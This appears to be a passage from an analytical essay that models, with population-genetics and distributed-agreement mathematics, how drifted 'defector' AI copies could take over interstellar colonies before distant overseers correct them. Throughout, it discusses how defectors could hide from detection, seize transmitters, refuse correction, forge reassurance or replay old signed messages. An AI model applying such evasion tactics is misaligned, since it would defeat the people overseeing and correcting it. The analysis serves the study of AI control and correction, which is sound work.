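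Whether the colony replaces its copies all at once or one by one makes little difference to how long a takeover lasts. Alexandre, Abbara and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Wright-Fisher and Moran models*, studied a population that renews a fixed fraction of its members at each step, from a single member up to everyone. One-by-one replacement, which seems more natural for software, doubles the strength of drift per generation and so halves a favoured line's chance of survival, from about 2*s* to about *s*. In the example, surviving lines take over only about 140 generations sooner.

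A neutral defector is far slower. In a colony of a million, chance moves its share by about 0.05 percentage points in a generation at most. A random walk covers a distance that grows with the square root of the number of steps, so crossing from zero to 100 percent takes millions of them. Kimura and the geneticist Tomoko Ohta worked out the average in 1969. *Species diversity in a metacommunity with patches connected by periodic coalescence* (2019) writes out their result for *N* haploid individuals. A type that starts at share *p* and eventually fixes takes

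−2N · ((1 − p)/p) · ln(1 − p)

generations on average, which is close to 2*N* for a single copy. The paper also checked the theory with 10,000 simulated populations of 128 individuals. Starting from equal shares, one type or the other took over after 175 generations on average, against a prediction of 177.

For the colony of a million, 2*N* is two million generations. *Stochasticity and evolutionary stability* gives a lower average of about *N*, or one million generations, if the colony replaces copies one at a time. The time varies widely, with a standard deviation of about half the average.

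If a defector with no advantage or disadvantage takes over a new colony of 100 copies, it does so in only about 200 generations. A defector at a disadvantage rarely takes over, but when it does, it takes the same time as one with an advantage of the same size. It can only spread by chance, and it has to spread quickly because a line that stays at a low share usually dies out.

### How long correction takes

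Let *L* be the distance in light years from the colony to whoever will correct it. Someone has to notice the defectors, which takes *D* years from the first one. A report then takes *L* years to arrive. The recipients take *Q* years to decide what to do, and their instruction takes another *L* years to travel back. The correction time is

D + Q + 2L.

If the takeover needs *T* years, the defectors finish first whenever the colony is farther away than

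L* = (T − D − Q)/2.

This is the critical distance: half the takeover time in light years, less half the time spent on noticing and deciding.

The correctors may have to send a ship, because the copies that receive a message might ignore it. If the ship travels at a fraction *v* of the speed of light, the return leg takes *L*/*v* years instead of *L*, and the critical distance shrinks to (*T* − *D* − *Q*)/(1 + 1/*v*). At a tenth of light speed, the divisor is 11 instead of 2.

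The table applies both formulas to an illustrative case of a million copies with *s* = 0.01. It sets *D* and *Q* to zero, which assumes that the colony notices its first defector at once and the correctors reply immediately.

| Length of a generation | Takeover time | Critical distance for a message | Critical distance for a ship at 10 percent of light speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 7.6 years | 3.8 light years | 0.7 light years |
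| 1 year | 2,760 years | 1,380 light years | 250 light years |
| 100 years | 276,000 years | 138,000 light years | 25,000 light years |

With one-day generations, correction would arrive too late even from the nearest star, because a report and its answer take 8.5 years, almost a year longer than the takeover. With one-year generations, correction can arrive in time at any colony within 1,380 light years. With 100-year generations, the critical distance exceeds the width of the Galaxy, so a prompt message would always arrive in time. Under the shorter estimate for surviving lines, the critical distances are about a quarter smaller, at 2.9, 1,050 and 105,000 light years respectively.

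Copying speed therefore matters as much as distance. Doubling a colony's distance and halving how often it makes new copies leaves the outcome unchanged. At the nearest star, correction arrives before a defector can take over if a generation lasts longer than about 27 hours. The threshold is about 26 days for a colony 100 light years away and about 72 years for one on the far side of the Galaxy. The makers of the system could limit how often a colony replaces its copies, but this would also slow legitimate improvements, and a defector that escaped the limit would gain a large advantage.

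The size of the advantage matters nearly as much. Takeover time is inversely proportional to *s*, so with one-year generations an advantage of 10 percent lowers the critical distance to about 140 light years, and an advantage of 0.1 percent raises it to about 13,800. Colony size has a much weaker effect because takeover time depends on its logarithm. Increasing the colony from a million copies to a billion lengthens the takeover by only half, to about 4,140 generations, and reducing it from a million to a thousand halves the takeover time.

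The formula is inaccurate when *Ns* is around 1 or less, because drift is then as strong as selection. For a thousand copies and *s* = 0.001, it gives 13,800 generations. The true average for a line that fixes is below 2,000, since even a neutral line takes no longer than that.

These times also assume that no other favoured line appears while the defectors are spreading. Park and colleagues show that this assumption holds only if *N* · *U* · ln *N* is much smaller than 1, where *U* is the chance that a new copy carries a favourable heritable change. In a colony of a million, *U* would have to be far below one in 14 million. Otherwise several lines grow at once and slow one another's spread, which biologists call clonal interference. For example, a faithful copy might discover a better way to build computers, which gives it a 2 percent advantage in copying. If it passes the method on only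 to its own successors, its line can overtake a defector line with a 1 percent advantage. A colony that installs every improvement in all its copies, including defectors, would lose this accidental protection.

### Whether defectors need to finish

The calculation ends at fixation, but a defector may do its damage long before that. If defectors control the colony once they make up half of it, they need about 1,380 generations in the example, and the critical distance for one-year generations drops to 690 light years. A single defector that runs the transmitter could stop the report from leaving. One that reached the archive of the founding goal might do more harm than a hundred thousand ordinary copies, without spreading. The times in the table therefore matter only when defectors' power depends on their numbers.

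Detection is unlikely to be instant either. Suppose nobody notices the defectors until they make up 1 percent of the colony, and they take control at 50 percent. The correctors then have only the time in between, ln(99)/*s*, or about 460 generations. With one-year generations, the critical distance falls to 230 light years. Even with 100-year generations it is only about 23,000 light years, so colonies that had seemed safe anywhere in the Galaxy are now unsafe across most of it. The colony's size does not affect these distances, because growing from 1 percent to 50 percent takes equally long in a large colony and a small one.

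A defector that hides can delay detection further. If *D* exceeds the takeover time, the critical distance is negative, and help would arrive too late however close it was. But a defector that behaves exactly like a faithful copy, including in how often others copy it, has no advantage and can spread only by drift. To spread faster it must behave differently, though the difference can be small. In a colony with full copying records, the number of copies that one individual leaves has an average of 1 and a standard deviation of about 1. Telling an average of 1.01 from an average of 1.00 with reasonable confidence would take records from about 40,000 copies of the suspect line. In a colony of a million, a line that large is already 4 percent of the population, although pooling records over many generations would allow earlier detection.

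Local checks may prevent the race between takeover and correction from starting. If supervisors remove 2 percent of defectors each generation, a line that gains 1 percent through faster copying shrinks by about 1 percent. In all the formulas, *s* is the advantage that remains after local supervision and resets, so a positive *s* assumes that the defectors have found something the supervisors miss.

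The correctors could also act without waiting for news. Suppose the founding system sends every colony an instruction once a century to restore all its copies from the archive. The instructions then arrive once a century however distant the colony is, so a defector has at most 100 years before the next one. The critical distance therefore applies only to correction that responds to a report. But scheduled instructions can't be tailored to a particular fault, and they work only if the colony still obeys them. Regular local resets can also restore the copies, without any signal.

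### When a colony refuses

An instruction that arrives in time may still fail. If defectors control the colony's weapons or power stations, they can refuse correction even when they are a small minority. If they have reached fixation, no one left in the colony wants to carry out the instruction. The correctors then have to send something that can defeat the whole colony.

The colony would have the advantage in a fight with an arriving ship. It has the energy of a star and the raw material of its planets, while the ship has only what it carried. The ship also has to slow down, and an engine powerful enough to stop it from a tenth of light speed would be visible from far away. If the colony can see the launch, it gets even more warning. A ship from 10 light years away takes 100 years to arrive at that speed, but the light from its launch arrives after 10, leaving the colony 90 years to prepare,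 or about 33,000 generations if each lasts a day.

The attackers might still win if their technology were far ahead, or if the makers had built a hidden shutdown command into every copy. The command could travel at light speed and would require far fewer resources than a fleet. It would also be very dangerous, since a defector that learned it could use it on faithful colonies.

Two colonies that descend from the same system may understand each other well enough to bargain instead of fighting, even after one has changed its goal. They could agree on a border and leave each other alone, and many settlements might tolerate a few harmless rebels on those terms. But a bargain leaves the new goal in place, so it isn't correction in the sense used here. Some correctors would go further and destroy the defecting colony so that a faithful one could replace it. That remedy depends on how colonies die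 and who refounds them.

### What a distant check can establish

A colony's report is out of date by the time it arrives. Suppose a colony with one-year generations reports that defectors make up 1 percent of its copies. If the correctors are 100 light years away and answer at once, defectors will make up about 7 percent when the instruction arrives. If the correctors are 500 light years away, the share will be about 99.5 percent. The second colony is well inside the critical distance of 1,380 light years, but 920 of the 2,760 years a takeover requires had passed before anyone sent the report.

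A message that all is well also goes out of date. It shows at most that all was well when it left, and may not show even that, because defectors can write reassuring messages. The correctors could send a question that only a colony with certain knowledge can answer, but a correct answer shows only that someone there had the knowledge when the question arrived. That could be a defector, since defectors descend from faithful copies and would usually inherit what those copies knew.

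Two faithful colonies may also disagree because they hold different versions of the founding goal. *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) describes a small-scale version of this in computers. Two processors read a clock as it advances, and one gets the old time while the other gets the new time, although nothing is broken. According to the paper, the only way to prevent this is to coordinate the readings with the clock's advance.

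A settlement could coordinate changes by giving each version of the goal a number and a starting date. In the earlier example, an update reaches colony A in year 10 and colony B, 60 light years from A, in year 50. If the starting date is year 50, both colonies switch that year, and A can calculate that it should see B using the old version until year 110.

Even without a common starting date, A can judge B fairly if it keeps track of distances. In year 80, A sees B as it was in year 20, before the update could have arrived, so A has no reason to be suspicious if B is still following the old version. In year 120, A sees B as it was in year 60. If B is still following the old version then, either it has rejected the update or the message got lost. A should ask before it acts, though the question and its answer will take 120 years.

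With starting dates, an update for the whole Galaxy might have to wait up to 100,000 years to take effect, even if it made an urgent repair to the goal that could do a lot of good in nearby colonies much sooner. If those colonies adopted it early, the settlement would again contain several legitimate versions.

When defectors are rare, even a fairly accurate check produces mostly false alarms. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 1,000 colonies in a settlement of a million have defected, and that a distant check flags 99 percent of those and 1 percent of the faithful ones. It would flag 990 defected colonies and 9,990 faithful ones. If the correctors attacked every flagged colony, about 91 percent of their targets would be innocent, and some of these innocent colonies might reasonably conclude that their attackers were the defectors.

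### Votes between colonies

A settlement could ask several colonies to agree before anyone acts. This protects against a single mistaken or dishonest accuser, but defectors may be among the voters and may tell different colonies different things. Lamport and colleagues studied this problem with a story about generals who surround a city and communicate by messenger. A commander sends the other generals an order. Lamport and colleagues wanted a method that ensures all loyal generals obey the same order, and that they obey the commander's order if the commander is loyal.

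Three colonies can't guarantee that the faithful ones will act together if one of the three may be a defector and messages carry no signatures. Suppose colony A tells B and C to restore a suspect colony, but C tells B that A said to wait. B can't tell whether C is lying or A sent two different messages. Since A may be faithful, B has to follow what A told it directly, and C has to do the same for the same reason. A defecting A can therefore send "restore" to B and "wait" to C, and the two faithful colonies will act against each other.

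Four colonies can agree even if one of them is a defector. A sends its instruction to B, C and D. Each of them passes on what it heard to the other two, then takes the majority of the three values it holds. If D lies about what it heard, B and C still each have two true values and one false one. If A is the defector and sends three different messages, the others at least end up with the same three values, so they all make the same choice. When there is no majority, they use a default they agreed on in advance.

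In general, tolerating *f* defectors without signatures takes at least 3*f* + 1 members. This follows from the fact that three colonies can't tolerate one defector among them. If 3*f* members could tolerate *f* defectors, three colonies could each simulate *f* of those members and so tolerate one. Lamport and colleagues show that more than two-thirds of the generals must be loyal even if they need only rough agreement, such as attacking within ten minutes of one another.

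The method also takes *f* + 1 rounds of messages, one for the original instruction and *f* for passing it on. According to Lamport and colleagues, Michael Fischer and Nancy Lynch proved that no method can guarantee agreement with fewer. Four colonies, all 10 light years apart, therefore need at least 20 years to reach agreement if one of them may be a defector. The correctors have to add those years to *Q*, the decision time. The delay is trivial if generations last a year, but if they last a day, it is almost three times as long as the whole takeover.

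Larger groups take longer to vote. To tolerate ten defecting colonies, a group needs 31 members and 11 rounds. Near the Sun, 31 neighbouring star systems fill a region nearly 30 light years across, so the vote could take about 300 years. The simplest version of the method would also need up to about two quadrillion messages. Lamport and colleagues note that members can combine many of these messages, though they expect the total to stay large.

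A defector might send nothing, so each colony also needs a deadline after which it treats a missing message as a refusal. Lamport and colleagues show that this requires a known maximum delay and clocks that stay closely synchronized. Both seem achievable between stars, but someone has to maintain them. Two stars moving apart at 30 kilometres a second, a typical speed, are a light year farther apart after 10,000 years. A colony using an old star map might treat an honest message as missing because it arrived late.

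Silence is hard to interpret because the sender may have defected, its transmitter may have failed, or a disaster may have destroyed it. With unsigned messages, a broken link counts towards the *f* failures just as a dishonest member does.

Signed messages remove the two-thirds requirement. Lamport and colleagues assume that nobody can forge a loyal general's signature or alter a signed message without detection, and that anyone can check a signature. If A sends "restore" to B and "wait" to C, B and C can exchange the signed originals and see that A has contradicted itself. Three colonies can then cope with one defector, and a larger group can cope with any number. The minimum of *f* + 1 rounds remains, so the four colonies still need 20 years.

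Signatures also help colonies that can't all reach one another directly. Without signatures, the method needs many independent routes between members, which a chain of colonies that talk only to their neighbours doesn't have. With them, the faithful colonies only need to form a connected network, since a defector in the middle can withhold a message but can't change it. Messages may have to be relayed more times, however. If there are *f* defectors and crossing the faithful network takes at most *d* steps, messages may need *f* + *d* steps in total. With one defector and a network five steps wide, that takes 60 years if each step is 10 light years.

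A signature proves where a message came from, but not that its contents are true. A colony that defectors have taken over still has its signing key, so it can send consistent lies under a genuine signature. Four colonies could also follow every step of an agreement method correctly and still agree on a false report. Lamport and colleagues point out that their methods guarantee only that all sound processors use the same input, which may be meaningless if the device that supplied it is faulty.

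Signatures also have to stay secure for as long as the messages are in use. The 1982 paper treats forgery by a malicious intelligence as a problem for cryptography, and a hostile colony could spend centuries trying to break a key while its neighbours waited for each other's votes. It could also replay an old message, such as a genuine report that all was well, signed by faithful copies that the defectors had since replaced. Lamport and colleagues recommend numbering signed messages so that no one can pass off an earlier one as new.

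## How defection passes from one colony to others

A colony that ignores every message can still change if copies from elsewhere replace its own. Such migration can bring faithful copies to a colony where defectors are spreading, or take defectors to colonies that are still faithful.

### Faithful copies coming in

Let defectors make up a share *x* of a colony and leave 1 + *s* copies for every one that a faithful copy leaves. Copying alone raises their share to *x*(1 + *s*)/(1 + *sx*). If faithful immigrants then replace a fraction *m* of the colony at random, the defectors' share becomes

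x′ = (1 − m) · x(1 + s)/(1 + sx).

While defectors are rare, the denominator is close to 1, so their share changes by a factor of about (1 − *m*)(1 + *s*) per generation. It shrinks if that factor is below 1, which requires

m > s/(1 + s).

The denominator grows with *x*, so the same flow also removes defectors that already make up the whole colony. *A Survey on Migration-Selection Models in Population Genetics* (2013) derives the equivalent rule for species with two copies of each gene. On an island that receives only the mainland's variant, a locally favoured variant is safe from loss if *m* < 1 − *w*₂₂/*w*₁₂, where *w*₁₂ is the fitness of an individual with one copy of the favoured variant and *w*₂₂ that of an individual with no copies. Setting *w*₁₂ to 1 + *s* and *w*₂₂ to 1 gives the haploid threshold.

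For *s* = 0.01 and a colony of a million, the threshold for eliminating defectors is about 9,900 replacements per generation. With fewer, defectors persist, and their share settles at 1 − *m*(1 + *s*)/*s*, which is about half the colony for 5,000 replacements and about 90 percent for 1,000.

Replacing defectors at a rate just above the threshold clears a colony slowly. With 20,000 replacements per generation, a fully defected colony is half faithful after about 40 generations and free of defectors after roughly 1,000. With 10,000, clearing the colony takes more than ten times as long.

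The immigrants replace copies at random, so nobody has to know which copies are defectors. A colony that can identify its defectors needs far fewer replacements. If defectors make up 1 percent of a million copies, replacing 2 percent of the defectors takes 200 new copies, while replacing 2 percent of the whole colony takes 20,000.

The *s* in the threshold is the defector's total advantage, which may come from several changes. In sexual species, mating can separate these changes. *Reproductive isolation via polygenic local adaptation in sub-divided populations* models an island that receives immigrants from a mainland, where the islanders have gene variants that each give them a small advantage. If few genes are involved, the favoured variants become steadily rarer as *m*/*s* rises, but if many are, the variants withstand moderate immigration and then collapse beyond a critical rate. This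 happens because selection removes the immigrants' genes in sets before mating can break the sets up. Software copies don't mate, so a defector's changes stay together. A defector with five changes worth 1 percent each persists until immigrants replace about 4.9 percent of the colony per generation, or 48,500 copies in a million.

Defectors may also do well at one star and badly at another. Suppose faithful copies produce 1 percent fewer copies than defectors in one colony and 2 percent more in a second, and each colony takes a fraction *m* of its copies from the other every generation. Under the two-population condition in *A Survey on Migration-Selection Models in Population Genetics*, selection and migration can't eliminate the defectors if *m*/0.01 − *m*/0.02 < 1, which means *m* is below 2 percent. That is about twice the threshold for one-way immigration, because some defectors that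 move to the second colony survive there long enough for their successors to return.

### One migrant per generation

These flows are thousands of times larger than the one immigrant per generation that is enough to limit divergence by drift. Lombardo, Gambassi and Dall'Asta (2013), in *Nonmonotonic Effects of Migration in Subdivided Populations*, give a formula that shows where the smaller number comes from. Take many haploid islands where selection is absent and a type has an average share of one half. The relative frequency of islands where its share is *x* is then proportional to

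[x(1 − x)]^(Nm − 1).

With fewer than one immigrant per generation, the exponent is negative and most islands consist almost entirely of one type. At exactly one, every share of a given type is equally common across the islands. Above one, most islands have a share close to the average.

The two thresholds are easy to confuse because both describe how much migration keeps populations alike, but one is for migration against drift and the other for migration against selection. Drift removes variation at a rate of about 1/*N* per generation, so migration matches it when *m* is about 1/*N*, which is one immigrant per generation in a colony of any size. Selection acts at rate *s* regardless of colony size, so migration has to reach about *s*, or *Ns* immigrants per generation.

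The two thresholds coincide when *s* is about 1/*N*. In a colony of 100 with *s* = 0.01, roughly one immigrant per generation is enough to meet both. In a colony of a million with the same *s*, one immigrant per generation would leave only about 100 faithful copies among a million defectors.

### Replacing copies from a local master

A single file is enough to supply 10,000 copies every generation, because the colony can run it 10,000 times. The colony may already have that file in its archive, in which case at most the authority to use it has to travel between stars, as with the resets described earlier. With *m* at 2 percent and one-year generations, each place in the colony would get a fresh copy from the master about every 50 years.

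This makes a high replacement rate practical, but replacement depends on the machinery that installs the copies. If defectors control that machinery, *m* falls to zero no matter how many orders arrive. If they alter the master copy, every replacement adds another defector.

### Counting colonies instead of copies

Defectors that have taken over a colony can send copies to others. This spread is much simpler to model if migrants are rare, the case that Marrec, Lamberti and Bitbol (2020) study in *Toward a universal model for spatially structured populations*. A newcomer's line then takes over a colony or dies out long before the next migrant arrives. Each colony is therefore all of one type whenever a migrant lands, so the model can track whole colonies instead of individual copies. Five colonies of 100 copies have 2^500 possible arrangements of faithful copies and defectors, but only 32 arrangements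 of faithful and defecting colonies.

Whether migration between stars would be rare in this sense depends on the length of a generation. In the earlier example of a million copies and *s* = 0.01, a takeover lasts less than eight years if a generation lasts a day, so one ship per century is rare. If a generation lasts a year, the takeover lasts 2,760 years, and ships would keep arriving during it. A neutral line needs about two million generations to take over, so migration would have to be far less frequent to count as rare for neutral defectors.

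Moawad, Abbara and Bitbol (2023), in *Evolution of cooperation in deme-structured populations on graphs*, calculate the probability that defection takes over every colony by multiplying two probabilities. The first is the probability that a defector takes over the colony where it arises, and the second is the probability that this colony then converts all the others.

Take two colonies of 100 copies each, with *s* = 0.01. By Kimura's formula, the first stage succeeds with probability 0.0229. Now one colony is entirely defecting and the other entirely faithful. A defector that migrates to the faithful colony again has a 0.0229 chance of taking over, while a faithful copy that goes the other way has a chance of 0.0032. If the colonies send migrants equally often, the first successful migrant is a defector with probability

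0.0229/(0.0229 + 0.0032) ≈ 0.88.

The overall probability is 0.0229 × 0.88, or about 0.0201. A single colony of 200 copies would give almost the same figure, 0.0202.

For *k* colonies of equal size that all exchange migrants at the same rate, the probability of the second stage is

(1 − γ)/(1 − γ^k),

where γ is the faithful migrant's chance of taking over a defecting colony divided by the defector's chance of taking over a faithful one. The table applies this to five colonies of 100 copies.

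| Selection coefficient of the defector | Takes over its own colony | Then spreads to the other four | Both stages | One colony of 500 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0229 | 0.862 | 0.0197 | 0.0198 |
| 0 | 0.01 | 0.2 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| −0.01 | 0.0032 | 0.0003 | about 1 in a million | about 1 in a million |

The migration rate doesn't appear in the formula, so within this regime it affects only how long the process takes. In the two-colony example, where each exchange sends one migrant in each direction, about one exchange in 38 converts a colony. If ships make this exchange once every thousand years, the average wait for a conversion is about 38,000 years.

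In large colonies, the outcome depends almost entirely on the first stage. With a million copies and *s* = 0.01, a lone defector has about a 2 percent chance of taking over a faithful colony, so each conversion takes about 50 defector arrivals on average. A lone faithful migrant has effectively no chance of converting a defecting colony back. If migration continues for long enough, a single defecting colony will therefore almost certainly convert all the others.

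A defecting colony's chance of taking over a faithful one depends on their relative sizes. *Fixation probabilities in network structured meta-populations* (Yagoobi and Traulsen, 2021) gives a formula for two populations that replace their members one at a time, where the larger one sends more migrants. By this formula, defectors with a 1 percent advantage in a colony of 100 copies have about a 15 percent chance of taking over a faithful colony of 1,000, and a 73 percent chance if the faithful colony also has 100. Defectors in a colony of 1,000 almost always take over a faithful colony of 100.

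### When the flow is uneven

The close match between five colonies and one large one illustrates a result that the geneticist Takeo Maruyama published in 1970, that dividing a population doesn't change a type's overall chance of fixation if migration is symmetric enough. Abbara and Bitbol (2023), in *Frequent asymmetric migrations suppress natural selection in spatially structured populations*, explain that this requires migration to leave the type's overall share unchanged. Colonies of equal size must therefore each send out as many migrants as they take in. A ring of such colonies meets the condition if they all send equal numbers of migrants clockwise, even though no two neighbours exchange migrants equally. The result also assumes that colonies never die out.

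Migration in a real settlement would probably be asymmetric. The founding system might send out many copies and take in few. Marrec and colleagues studied a star network with this shape, in which a central population is connected to several outer ones that have no links to each other.

Suppose the centre and four outer colonies have 100 copies each, and the centre sends each outer colony ten times as many migrants as it gets back. If one of the five colonies, chosen at random, consists entirely of defectors and *s* = 0.01, Marrec and colleagues' formula gives it a 53 percent chance of converting the rest, compared with 86 percent when migration is equal in both directions. If the centre took in almost no migrants, the chance would fall to 20 percent, whatever the defectors' advantage, because every later copy would descend from the centre, which has a one-in-five chance of being the defecting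 colony.

Biologists call such a network a suppressor of selection because it makes both advantages and disadvantages matter less. With *s* = −0.01 and the same tenfold imbalance, a defecting colony has a 2.5 percent chance of converting the others, about 80 times its chance under even migration. A settlement dominated by its founding system is therefore better protected against favoured defectors in the outer colonies but more exposed to chance defection in the founding system.

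Migration that runs mostly toward the centre can amplify selection, but only slightly and only for a limited range of advantages. If the outer colonies each send the centre ten times as many migrants as they get back, a defecting colony with a 0.1 percent advantage has a 32 percent chance of converting the others, compared with 29 percent under even migration. With a 1 percent advantage, the uneven flow no longer helps it.

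*Impact of complex spatial population structure on early and long-term adaptation* (2024) finds that a line of five populations strongly suppresses selection when migrants mostly move in one direction. In the extreme case, a favoured type does no better than a neutral one. Colonies that spread outward from one star would resemble this line if few copies travelled back.

When migrants are common, colonies contain a mix of types and can no longer be counted as single units. Abbara and Bitbol studied this case with populations that grow, shrink back to a fixed size and exchange members. For types with a small advantage in large populations, every network with uneven flows lowered the average chance of fixation, and more uneven flows lowered it further. A type had a better chance than in one large population if it began in a population that sent out more migrants than it received, and a worse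 chance if it began elsewhere. *Mutant fate in spatially structured populations on graphs* reports simulations showing the same suppression in a star of five populations of about 100 members each, under conditions outside those the earlier mathematics assumed.

All these results assume that a type has the same advantage everywhere. Fruet, Alexandre and colleagues (2026), in *Environment heterogeneity creates fast amplifiers of natural selection in graph-structured populations*, let the advantage vary and found that uneven migration could then amplify selection. This happens when a type does best in the populations that send out the most migrants. In one of their networks, one population sends out more migrants than the others, and selection is amplified only if the new type's advantage is larger there by a greater factor than migration is. For example, if that population sends out twice as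 many migrants as the others, the new type's advantage there must be more than twice its advantage elsewhere.

Defectors that were especially good at running shipyards could meet this condition, since the colonies with the most shipyards would launch the most ships. They might also spread faster, because amplification in these networks came with faster fixation when migration was frequent. Fruet and colleagues still found that suppression was the most common effect, since amplification needs a particular match between the advantage and the migration flow.

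When migrants are rare, a refuge can also cause amplification. A refuge is a population where the new type has a large enough advantage that the old type can't retake it. If it is at the centre of a star-shaped network, it can keep sending out migrants until one succeeds. For defectors, the refuge could be a single colony whose local conditions happen to suit them.

### When defecting colonies send more ships

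In most of these models, a population's composition has little effect on how many migrants it sends. This seriously limits how well the models apply to colonies, because a colony whose goal changes could easily build more or fewer ships. Marrec and colleagues' formula gives an estimate of the possible effect, since its γ also depends on colony size and a larger colony sends more migrants. If defectors have no advantage inside a colony but a defecting colony sends twice as many migrants as a faithful one, γ is 0.5. A defecting colony's chance of converting the rest then rises from 20 percent to 52 percent in a settlement of five colonies, and from 0.1 percent to 50 percent in a settlement of a thousand.

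The same assumption matters for faithful copies that make sacrifices for their colony. Moawad and colleagues studied a game in which cooperators give up some of their own fitness to benefit others in their population, and defectors, in the game theorist's sense, give up nothing. Natural selection didn't favour cooperation in any of the networks they examined. In a large population, a cooperator's disadvantage depended almost entirely on how much it gave up, because everyone around it received the benefit. Moawad and colleagues note that cooperation can do better when populations with more cooperators grow larger and contribute more to the next generation. So if the founding goal requires such sacrifices, migration won't protect it unless the colonies that make them also send out more copies.

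### Colonies that close their doors

A colony can refuse AI copies sent from other stars, because software does nothing until someone runs it. If the colony never runs foreign copies, its migration rate is zero. Populations in biological island models can't normally choose this, since an island can't keep birds from arriving.

Closing every colony to migration limits how far defection spreads. Suppose, for illustration, that a settlement has a thousand large colonies, and that over some long period each has a 1 percent chance of falling to defectors that arise within it. If all the colonies are closed, about ten fall on average. If they stay open and migration continues for long enough, almost all of them eventually fall, because defectors are nearly certain to take over at least one colony and can spread from there. But closed colonies can't receive faithful copies from their neighbours,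 so those that fall must recover from their own archives or stay lost.

A colony could instead compare each arriving copy with its own master file and reject any copy that differs. This would be a very effective filter, but it would make the arrivals almost pointless, because the colony could have made an identical copy itself. The colony would want new knowledge from its neighbours, such as designs or records of experience, and that can carry drift too. Present-day language models have picked up another model's drift just from reading its transcript.

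Refusing to run foreign software doesn't protect a colony from an armed ship. Unlike gradual migration, conquest can replace a whole colony at once, regardless of which type copies itself faster. The defenders' chances depend partly on how much warning they get.

As in the earlier example of a ship sent against a defecting colony, news of the launch can arrive first. The ship covers a distance *L* at speed *v* in *L*/*v* years. A warning that leaves the launch site τ years after the ship needs *L*/*c* years, where *c* is the speed of light. The target's warning time is therefore

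L/v − L/c − τ.

Over 10 light years, with the warning sent immediately, this gives:

| Speed of the ship | Warning time |
|---|---|
| 50 percent of light speed | 10 years |
| 90 percent of light speed | 13 months |
| 99 percent of light speed | 37 days |

If attackers launch a ship at 99 percent of light speed toward a target 10 light years away, a warning sent from their system 37 days later reaches the target no sooner than the ship. A warning from a third colony has farther to travel. If that colony is 3 light years from the attackers and 9 from the target, its warning arrives 12 years after the launch. This is eight years before a ship at half light speed would arrive, but almost two years after a ship at 99 percent would.

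Defectors sent as a radio signal travel at light speed, so a warning can't overtake them. A colony that automatically runs whatever its neighbours transmit could therefore be infected before it learned that a neighbour had changed. It could gain time by holding every new file in quarantine. A ten-year quarantine would let a warning arrive in time if the neighbours noticed the problem within ten years of sending the file, but it would also delay legitimate repairs by ten years.

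### Whether one colony is enough

These calculations are mostly about whether defectors will take over the whole settlement. That may be the wrong measure of harm if one colony could cause a disaster across the Galaxy. Some writers on space settlement argue that this makes expansion dangerous. More colonies protect a civilisation against local accidents, but they also create more places where someone could start a disaster that spreads.

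One suggested example is a self-replicating weapon that travels from star to star. Another is vacuum decay, the hypothetical collapse of empty space into a more stable state. If someone triggered it, a region with different physical laws could expand at the speed of light. There would be no warning, and no known defence would work. Nobody knows whether this is physically possible or how much energy it would take to start.

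The argument depends on how many colonies could independently start a disaster. If each of a million colonies has a one-in-a-billion chance per century of starting a galaxy-wide disaster, the settlement as a whole has about a one-in-a-thousand chance per century. A disaster then becomes more likely than not after about 69,000 years, which is less time than light takes to cross the Galaxy.

A later version of the argument considers how a civilisation could lower the risk. The danger comes from having many colonies that are powerful and can diverge from one another, so removing any of these features would help:

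- A limit on each colony's energy could put some disasters out of reach, but someone would have to enforce the limit, and the enforcer's own goals could drift.
- A civilisation could settle fewer stars, at the cost of whatever good it would have done with the rest.
- It could put the same AI system in charge of every colony, so that all of them behaved predictably.

A settlement of AI copies would start out with some protection, because identical copies in similar circumstances would tend to make the same choice. A million colonies would therefore not be a million independent chances of a dangerous choice. Defectors would weaken this protection by making colonies differ, and a dangerous flaw in the original system would remove it entirely, since every copy would have the flaw.

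One objection is that a civilisation able to settle other stars would almost certainly have built superintelligent AI first. Each colony would then have capable local controllers, outsiders would have no great technological lead, and distant backups could restore whatever a local attack destroyed. This is a good answer to many kinds of accident and attack, but it is less convincing for defectors, because the local controllers are themselves copies that could defect. Backups would also be of little use against a disaster that reached every colony holding one.

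Another reply is that a large civilisation can tolerate a few rebels if they are too weak to threaten it. Colonies would be built to communicate and share knowledge, so local disagreements wouldn't have to destroy the unity of the whole. This is plausible when the harm rebels can do depends on their numbers or resources. In the example of a thousand closed colonies, the loss of ten would be bad but bearable. But if a single defecting colony could start a galaxy-wide disaster, closing the colonies would offer almost no protection, because the chance that at least one defects is still above 99.99 percent.

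## What colony death and refounding do by chance alone

The calculations so far leave out colony death. In Levins's patch model, colonies die and others refound them, but the model doesn't distinguish faithful colonies from defecting ones.

If faithful and defecting colonies die equally often and are equally likely to send the replacement, colony deaths leave the defectors' share of the settlement unchanged on average. They can still affect the outcome through random drift, because each new colony grows from a small sample of copies. Unequal death rates can remove defectors or spread them, and need separate treatment.

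In a colony of a million copies, half of them defectors, ordinary drift moves the defectors' share by about 0.05 percentage points per generation. If ten copies picked at random from that colony start a new one, the defectors' share there typically differs from the original colony's by about 16 points. This sampling adds as much drift as 100,000 ordinary generations. If only one copy starts the new colony, the defectors' share is either zero or 100 percent.

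### Founders from one colony or from many

The effect of refounding depends on where the founders come from. Slatkin (1977), in *Gene Flow and Genetic Drift in a Species Subject to Frequent Local Extinctions*, defined two extreme cases. In the *migrant pool*, all surviving colonies contribute copies to a common pool, and the founders of each new colony are a random draw from it. In the *propagule pool*, all the founders of a new colony come from one existing colony. (A propagule is a group that sets out to found a population.)

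Slatkin first studied populations that receive immigrants from an outside source with a fixed mix of types, and he left out selection. His result is easiest to see through F_ST, the measure of how much colonies differ. For established colonies with *Nm* immigrants per generation, F_ST is about 1/(1 + 2*Nm*). For new colonies with *k* founders each from the migrant pool, it is 1/*k*. Refounding from the migrant pool therefore increases the differences between colonies if

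k < 1 + 2Nm

and reduces them if *k* is larger. With two immigrants per generation, established colonies have an F_ST of 0.2. New colonies with three mixed founders have an F_ST of 0.33, so they differ more than the old ones, while new colonies with ten mixed founders have an F_ST of 0.1.

Refounding from the propagule pool always increases the differences between colonies in this model. The founders start with whatever was unusual about their parent colony, and sampling adds further differences. With ten founders from one colony, F_ST in the example is 0.28 instead of 0.1.

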